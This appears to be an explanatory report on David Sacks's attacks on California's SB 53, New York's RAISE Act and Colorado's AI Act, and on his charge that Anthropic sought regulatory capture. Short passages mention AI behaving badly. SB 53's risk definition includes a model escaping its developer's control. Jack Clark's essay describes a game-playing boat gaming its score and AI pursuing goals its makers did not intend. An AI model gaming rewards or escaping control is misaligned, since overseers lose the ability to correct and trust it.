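# David Sacks's criticism of state AI laws and of Anthropic

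## What was Sacks's role, and what do the laws he attacked require?

David Sacks, an American venture capitalist, was President Donald Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, informally the "AI czar", from the start of Trump's second term in January 2025 until March 2026. In that post, he argued that a "patchwork" of differing state laws was overburdening the AI industry and that one federal standard should replace them. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of using fear to win regulation that suits it. The dispute centres on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act. The California and New York laws are now nearly identical, while Colorado's covers a different subject.

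### The AI czar

Trump announced on 5 December 2024 that Sacks would be his White House AI and crypto czar (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks came to the job from investing. He is a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017, and co-hosts "All-In", a podcast in which technology investors discuss business and politics.

Sacks was the first person to hold the post. He was a "special government employee", a status for people who do temporary work for the government, and federal rules limit such employees to 130 days of work in any 12 months. Only days worked count toward the limit, as the Reuters reporter Nandita Bose explained when he left, so Sacks could hold the post for some fourteen months. He could also remain a partner at Craft Ventures during that time.

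An adviser of this kind has influence but very little legal power. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) places the job within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and does not regulate companies. Sacks could draft proposals and argue for them in public and in the Oval Office, with the authority of someone the president listened to. He could not issue a regulation, sue a state or strike down a statute. Policy still moved in the direction he wanted. Bose credits him with presiding over a loosening of Biden-era limits on shipments of AI chips to China.

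On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had used up his days. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of industry and academic experts, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House had named the council's first members on 25 March in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Sacks said that as co-chair he could make recommendations on "an expanded range of technology topics", not only AI, in remarks quoted in DL News's *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*.

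Sacks left the White House but kept direct access to the president, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). In the spring of 2026, for example, the White House considered a 90-day government review of the most capable models before their release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI, and Trump then weakened the plan. This sequence does not prove that Sacks's advice was decisive, and he was not the only one giving it, but Trump clearly still listened to him after he gave up the title. This explains why later press accounts could accurately describe him both as a former official and as a current adviser. In June, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Fox Business) described his role as past, though he was still calling for "one rulebook" on television. In September, *It's up to AI developers to ensure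 their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) called him a "top Trump adviser on AI".

In October 2026, Trump gave Sacks's former title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads a new White House "Super Intelligence Force", according to Duster (2026) in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act: catastrophic risk

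California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The statute applies to very few companies, mainly because its definitions are narrow (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

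A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

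"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, copyright, privacy or job losses.

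A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only in-house. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from in-house use about every three months.

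Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report on each new model. Like large developers, they must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees in safety roles who report serious dangers.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety methods, and the state can penalise a company for failing to do what it said it would do. The law does not require a licence or government approval before release, and it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which applies to large frontier developers and is capped at $1 million per violation. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves.

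In the autumn of 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act was still in its original, tougher form. The legislature had passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models, regardless of its revenue. It also covered some smaller models that a developer had made by "distillation", which means training them on a larger model's output.

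The bill differed most from California's law in barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Because this rule governed conduct, a company could have published everything, followed its own protocol exactly, and still have broken the law by releasing a model that a court later found too dangerous. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

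Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a "chapter amendment" with the agreed changes. The amendment passed the legislature on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

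The new article follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, with the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue threshold, and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, note that Hochul gave no public reason for the change. They guess that California's approach looked less likely to provoke the industry.

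Some differences survive, and a compliance lawyer would notice them:

- New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, against California's 15 days, and the clock can start at a reasonable belief that an incident has happened.
- A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it.
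- The new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so New York's obligations could drift away from California's without another vote in the legislature.
- New York's act has no whistleblower section, probably, Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest, because the state's general whistleblower law may already apply.

Neither law covers ordinary businesses that use AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the New York act. The same follows from California's definition, which depends on who trained the model.

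### The Colorado AI Act: jobs, loans and housing

Colorado's law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, is older and applies to a much broader group. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) focuses on "consequential decisions", which affect whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, health care, schooling, legal help or an essential government service, and on what terms. It classifies an AI system of any size as "high-risk" if the system makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in one. It does not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk.

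Colorado's act therefore has no threshold of computing power or revenue. It applies to "developers", who build or substantially modify high-risk systems, and to "deployers", who use them. For example, a property company that buys software to screen tenants is a deployer and has a list of duties under the act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to the company because it does not train models.

Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defines as the use of an AI system resulting in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Developers must give their customers documentation on training data, known limits and testing for bias. Deployers must run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell people when AI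 is helping to decide their case. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from some of these duties if they do not train the system on their own data.

The act also presumes that a company took reasonable care if it followed the listed steps, and it gives a defence to a company that follows a recognised risk framework and finds and fixes its own violations. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

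None of these duties came into force. The original start date was 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature moved it to 30 June 2026 in a special session, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025) reported. Colorado then replaced the act before the new date.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Colorado AI Act, 2024 |
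|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Developers of frontier models with over $100m in training compute | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Developers and users of AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents in 15 days | Publish a safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents in 72 hours; file ownership details | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; impact assessments; notice and appeal |
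| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; new state office for filings and fees | Attorney general |
| **Top penalty** | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $20,000 per violation |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 30 June 2026 after a delay; replaced first |

### How federal law can displace state law

Sacks's remedy for the patchwork of state laws was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by including a provision in a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Even without such a provision, a court can find preemption if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's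 purpose, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate.

Congress can set a national standard for AI and bar states from adding to it. It can also impose a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, even if no federal rule replaces them. Attempts to block state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025.

A president acting alone has much less power to override state law. An executive order instructs the executive branch. It can direct government lawyers to argue in court that a state law is unconstitutional, or direct an agency to consider a rule, but it does not repeal state law. A company that stopped complying with SB 53 because of an executive order would have no defence if California's attorney general sued it for penalties. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given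 them power over the subject.

For AI, Congress has mostly not done so. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would override state rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority, since it has never regulated AI developers in this way, and they think preemption is most likely to come through an act of Congress. The law firm Mintz, in *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, also sees significant legal constraints on agencies displacing state AI requirements without new legislation. These are forecasts by lawyers and analysts, not rulings, but they rest on the settled principle that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

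SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own. New York copied this arrangement, but developers there must still send the state a copy of each report. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, much as Sacks wanted Congress to override California's AI rules.

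## What did Sacks say against the state laws, and do his objections fit them?

Sacks made most of his public case against the state laws between October 2025 and January 2026, on his podcast, on X, on television and at Davos. He argued that complying with dozens of different laws would hurt small companies, that Colorado's law would push left-wing politics into AI models, and that state regulation would help China overtake the United States. The argument about small companies is weak against SB 53 and much stronger against laws he mentioned less often.

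In a Bloomberg interview on 12 December 2025, which Insurance Journal republished, Sacks called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York.

Sacks does not criticize the RAISE Act by name in any of the statements discussed here. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, lists New York's act among the laws the administration calls "woke" and cites an X post by Sacks from 8 December 2025. But an account of that post by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) mentions only California, Colorado and Illinois. Industry groups did attack the act by name. The trade association NetChoice said in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the act would add to a harmful patchwork. American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, said in *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH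 ECONOMY* that it would hand much of the market to entrenched companies. Both groups were opposing the original, tougher version.

### "Fifty different directions"

Sacks explained his objections most fully in early October 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53, in the All-In Podcast episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models, State AI Regulation*. His co-host Jason Calacanis wrongly introduced the law as requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Sacks more accurately described it as requiring them to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and said it was less intrusive than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom had vetoed. He said that if reporting were all there was to it, it would be red tape but "it wouldn't be so bad".

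Sacks worried that all 50 states would regulate AI separately, with "fifty different states running in fifty different directions", as he said in the December interview. Each state would have its own deadlines, its own list of things to report and its own office to report to, which he called "a trap for startups". MeriTalk quoted him as saying this was "maybe even worse than the EU", because the EU had at least tried to settle on one authority. He also expected California to go further, because Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, and his allies wanted to pass 17 more AI bills.

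The comparison with Europe is accurate about the number of authorities but not about how strict the rules are. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses as well as general-purpose models. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, which is up to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

In the X post of 8 December, Sacks added a constitutional argument. He said AI is interstate commerce, because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third, and that the Framers meant to reserve interstate commerce for the federal government. Congress can regulate it, but *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) explains that states can also pass laws that affect it, within limits. Perault and Ramaswamy write for Andreessen Horowitz,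 a venture capital firm that lobbied for federal preemption, and they share many of Sacks's complaints. A court can strike down a state law that discriminates against outsiders, or whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Compliance costs alone are rarely enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though it affected farmers in other states. *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a legal analysis by the startup lobby American Innovators Network, concedes that states have a fairly strong legal position when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders.

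### A thousand bills and three frontier laws

On the podcast Sacks distinguished bills from laws, saying that legislatures had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and had passed 118. He did not keep that distinction at Davos on 21 January 2026. "If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", he said, America could lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. He was speaking hypothetically, but 1,200 is roughly the number of AI bills that states introduce in a year, and most of those fail to pass.

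MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a firm that tracks legislation for corporate clients, counted 1,136 bills and 136 new laws by 21 November 2025. The laws break down as follows:

- 65 dealt with deepfakes.
- 19 put duties only on public bodies.
- 26 imposed no duties on anyone, for example by setting up a study group.
- 26 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Only one of these, SB 53, was a frontier safety law.

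MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the firm's final count for the year as 144 laws, 28 of which put duties on private companies.

Other trackers get different totals because they define an "AI bill" differently. MultiState includes driverless cars and facial recognition. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws enacted that year, according to its director in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

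The trackers agree better on the laws that matter most to companies. Hayden examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33 that regulated developers or deployers, in 12 states. Hayden was writing to rebut Sacks, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) has a similar count, listing 27 laws in 14 states with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers. A few dozen laws in a dozen or so states are far from 50 states going in 50 directions, though they can still be a nuisance, particularly if California is one of those states.

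Frontier safety laws are rarer still. Dunne (2026) reports in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that Illinois became the third state with one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated on purpose. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections. New York's rewrite also reduced the patchwork of state laws, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it for that reason.

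Sacks's prediction that reporting rules would lead to heavier ones has held up better. Illinois kept the California model but added yearly audits by outside firms. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. The Illinois bill passed with nearly unanimous support, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), so Republicans voted for it too.

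### What a startup would have to do

Take a company with $20 million in annual revenue that sells software for ranking job applicants. It built the software on a model that it rents from a frontier developer with billions in revenue. Their duties differ sharply:

| | Startup selling hiring software | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; summarise in-house risks about every three months; report incidents in 15 days |
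| **RAISE Act, as amended** | None | Much the same framework; report incidents in 72 hours; file ownership details and pay fees |
| **Illinois SB 315** | None | Much the same framework; yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| **Colorado AI Act, 2024 (never in force)** | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; documentation for customers | The same duties for any system it builds for such decisions |

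Fifty copies of SB 53 would still impose no duties on this startup. It would be covered if it trained its own frontier model, but that would probably cost more than its annual revenue, and even then it would have only the lighter duties. So SB 53 was a poor example of a trap for startups. Fifty copies would be a real chore for the frontier developer, which would have to track 50 deadlines and file 50 sets of reports. But it could reuse most of the work, because the underlying safety framework would be nearly the same.

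The startup does face a patchwork of laws, though, because of what its product does. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) uses a hiring tool as its example. California requires bias testing and four years of records, New York City requires an independent audit and its own form of notice, and Colorado's act would have required impact assessments. Hayden notes that Illinois bars employers from using predictive software in ways that discriminate, including through an applicant's zip code. Some of these rules apply to the employer rather than the software company, but employers will want a product that lets them comply.

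State laws are harder on a chatbot startup. By Brennen's count, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. Oregon's lets individuals sue. According to Engine, Tennessee's makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things as ordinary as simulating human conversation or giving emotional support, which Engine calls the most aggressive line any legislature has drawn. Sacks described this kind of inconsistency, but it doesn't come mainly from Democrats. Eight of the 14 states that passed such laws were under full Republican control. Sacks also said in the December post that states could go on regulating child safety, which is the purpose of many chatbot laws. His "one rulebook" would therefore leave in place a good part of the patchwork that startups face.

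### Costs passed down to startups

Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that startups dispute the claim that a revenue threshold spares them. Engine argues that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. This is plausible, because a frontier developer could raise its prices to cover compliance, release a model later, or restrict what customers may do with it.

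As a hypothetical example of the price effect, if a developer with $10 billion in revenue spent $20 million a year complying with the frontier laws and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.2%. A startup that spends $2 million a year on access to the model would pay $4,000 more. A delayed or withdrawn model could cost the startup far more, but none of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before release.

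Perault and Ramaswamy make the best case that such laws hurt small companies. A startup often has no general counsel, so the founders do the paperwork. It cannot easily keep its product out of one state, and if it publishes an open model, anyone can use that model in New York, even if the licence forbids it. But they were writing in September 2025 about Colorado's act and the original RAISE Act, and New York has since brought its act into line with SB 53, including its revenue threshold. The argument still holds against Colorado's act, which had no such threshold.

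The published cost estimates don't settle much, because they mostly measure something else:

- The Fortune piece says compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. It credits this to "industry estimates", which leaves unclear which laws and companies they cover.
- It also gives a figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California. That is for privacy and cybersecurity rules, so it is no guide to the cost of SB 53.
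- Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. This at least measures what happened after a law passed, but that law applies to small companies directly.
- Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, cites a forecast that Colorado's act would cost more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output in the technology sector. Nobody can check the forecast against events, since the act never took effect.

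On the other side, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the cost of frontier laws is "a rounding error" for the companies they cover. He has also seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation. But the frontier laws are so new that this lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they do no harm.

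### Colorado and "woke AI"

On the podcast, Sacks used the example of a mortgage application to explain his objection to Colorado's act. A loan officer uses AI to judge applicants by credit rating and savings. Race isn't on the form, and nobody considers it. If a protected group still gets fewer loans, Sacks said, the decision could count as discrimination, and the developer could be liable even though its model gave a truthful answer. The only way he could see for developers to comply was to "build in a new DEI layer" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that would stop models from giving such answers, which he said would bring back "woke AI."

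Sacks made the point again on the Fox Business programme "Kudlow" on 16 December 2025, as reported in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. He asked how a developer could know all the ways people would use its model, and said a DEI layer would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

Sacks was right that Colorado's act could make the company that built an AI tool liable. Discrimination in lending and hiring was already illegal, as he said, but the act placed a new duty on the toolmaker. He was also right that the act reached beyond intentional discrimination. Its definition covers "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and a neutral rule can have an unlawful impact.

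But his example leaves out the word "unlawful". Under the usual test in employment and housing law, a worse result for one group (a disparate impact) isn't enough to make a rule illegal. The lender can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will repay, but it loses if a less discriminatory rule would work as well. On this reading, a lender that relies on a sound credit rating would usually be safe under Colorado's act, and so would the developer.

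The developer's duty was also limited to using reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. A developer did not have to foresee everything a customer might do, which largely answers Sacks's question on "Kudlow". A DEI layer was also not the only way to comply, since a developer that followed the steps listed in the act was presumed to have used reasonable care.

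A lawyer for Sacks's side would have good answers. The attorney general could challenge the presumption, and no court had ruled on what "unlawful impact" meant for an AI model. A cautious developer might try to avoid penalties by adjusting its model until different groups got similar results, whether or not the law required it. The act also exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which Sacks could fairly call taking a side. The First Amendment objection isn't frivolous if the state's pressure leads a company to change a truthful answer.

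Colorado's defenders would reply that the act regulated decisions about loans and jobs, as states have long done, and not a chatbot's opinions. They could add that changing someone's score because of their race would itself be unlawful differential treatment under the act. The act's wording better supports their view of what it required. Sacks's case is stronger as a prediction about how nervous companies would behave, but nobody could test that prediction because the act never came into force.

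His other example was a bad one. In the December post he said "ideological meddling" of this kind was how "we ended up with 'black George Washington'", a reference to historical pictures generated by Google's Gemini. Google had to apologise for those pictures in February 2024, three months before Polis signed Colorado's act. No state had made Google produce them, and the act concerns decisions such as whether someone gets a mortgage, not historical pictures.

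A state can write such a law to avoid Sacks's objection. Texas's 2025 law bans using AI to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, but under that law disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Polis already had doubts about Colorado's approach when he signed its law, and Thierer quotes him as saying then that it would "create a complex compliance regime". On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that, according to Engine, relies on notice and disclosure and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments.

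Sacks had predicted on the podcast that Democratic states would spread the ban on algorithmic discrimination if Congress did nothing. Congress did nothing, but Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections of this kind in 2026. Still, New York's Senate passed a bill modelled on Colorado's that year and sent it to the Assembly.

### The race with China

Sacks brought up China nearly every time he attacked the state laws, usually in a sentence or two. On the podcast he said burdensome state rules would let China get ahead. In the December post he wrote that America could not win the AI race with "a confusing patchwork of regulation".

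On the podcast, Sacks also gave his best explanation of how this would happen. He argued that American internet companies came to dominate the world in the 1990s partly because a startup that won its home market had won the largest market there was. A Dutch or French startup had to start again under new rules in the next country. If every American state wrote its own rules, American companies would lose that advantage.

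This is a reasonable argument about companies that sell AI products across the country, such as the hiring startup. It applies less to the contest between the most advanced American and Chinese models, which is what people usually mean by the AI race. SB 53 would affect that contest only if it noticeably slowed a frontier developer, and it mostly requires the developer to publish documents and report accidents. Sacks did not estimate how much delay those requirements would cause.

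Some critics doubted that China was the real concern. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, complained that the White House treated China as a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell to Beijing. This is a fair criticism of the White House's consistency, but it does not show that Sacks was wrong about state laws. The administration's later conduct is a bigger problem for his argument. By July 2026, according to Brennen, it had restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national security grounds, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

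## Was Anthropic pursuing regulatory capture, as Sacks said?

Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company or industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example to burden rivals. Anthropic did help shape SB 53, and the law suits the company. But Anthropic did not cause most of the state laws Sacks disliked, and SB 53 spares nearly all the startups he said he was defending. The public record is not enough to determine whether Anthropic's warnings about AI are sincere, though even some harsh critics think its staff believe them.

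### The exchange in October 2025

The dispute began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He had given it as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. The essay compares people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark said, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

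He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals in ways their makers don't intend. His example was a boat in a video game that kept circling, despite crashing and catching fire, because circling scored more points than finishing the race. He also worried that AI tools had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

The essay's policy advice was mild. Clark wanted companies to listen to people's worries, and he urged the public to force companies to share data on jobs and child safety and to publish details on misaligned systems. He mentioned no state law. A suspicious reader could still find support for Sacks's charge, since Clark predicted a crisis and said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

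Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

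A couple of days later, a Bloomberg column argued that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of its principles on AI. "Nothing could be further from the truth", Sacks answered, noting that the White House had just approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, he said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

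Sacks had some basis for calling Anthropic a consistent foe of the Trump administration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events, according to Axios' *New AI battle*. He had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. But Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and signed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War that July, which a consistent foe would be unlikely to do.

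On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman disclosed that he is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks restated his complaint, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic-led states like California.

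That post conflates two laws. Sacks's "woke AI" argument was about Colorado's act, while the California law that Anthropic endorsed deals only with catastrophic risk. His best defence would be that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked Colorado's act as well.

Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which did not name Sacks. He listed Anthropic's work for the government and said the company preferred a single federal standard. He also said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. In response to the charge of political bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less biased than most major rivals.

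### Did Anthropic cause the state laws?

Anthropic can't have been "principally responsible" for most of what the states did. Colorado passed its act in May 2024, and Sacks doesn't connect Anthropic to it in his posts. The state laws of 2025 mostly covered subjects other than frontier safety, such as deepfakes.

Sacks's charge has more basis in the case of SB 53, but Anthropic didn't start that law either. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom set up a working group to recommend how California should regulate AI, and Scott Wiener said he wrote SB 53 to match its findings, according to KQED. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, four days before the legislature's deadline to pass it. It was the first large AI company to do so, and KQED wrote that its support might help persuade Newsom to sign.

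But Anthropic had worked on the bill's text before endorsing it. The legislature had narrowed the bill to large developers the week before the endorsement, and Amodei says that Anthropic "proposed an early version" of the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. New York later copied that threshold. This gives some support to a more careful version of the charge, made by Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI. According to Nolan, Krishnan said that AI safety groups were relying on their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

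Anthropic's public opposition to the proposed ten-year moratorium, which it called "too blunt", is better evidence for Sacks. Amodei objected that the moratorium would block state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. If it had passed, SB 53 would have been unenforceable until the mid-2030s. Still, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, a margin that is hard to attribute to one company.

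### Who gains from SB 53?

Sacks's economic argument is a standard one. Some costs of complying with a law, such as lawyers and reporting systems, are about the same for large and small companies, so they take a bigger share of a small company's revenue. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that burdens its smaller rivals more than itself.

Suppose that complying with the frontier laws costs $20 million a year, whatever the company's size:

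| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the SB 53 threshold | $500m | 4% |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | $7bn | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65bn | 0.03% |

Both Anthropic figures are annualised. Amodei gave the earlier one, and the later one is from a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026). By these figures, Sacks's argument has become stronger as Anthropic has grown. But it applies only to developers big enough to have the main duties, and a company that trains frontier models on $500 million of revenue has far larger expenses than compliance. A typical startup pays nothing. The cost would be an even smaller burden for Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and earn much more, than it is for Anthropic.

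Anthropic also had a commercial interest in SB 53 that was unrelated to its size, because it spends money on safety and wanted its competitors to have to do so too. It already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so the bill required little that it wasn't doing. Anthropic (2025) said so when it endorsed the bill, adding that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. It worried that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, and it openly called for "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". The public may also benefit from the same rule, so Anthropic's commercial interest alone doesn't make its support regulatory capture.

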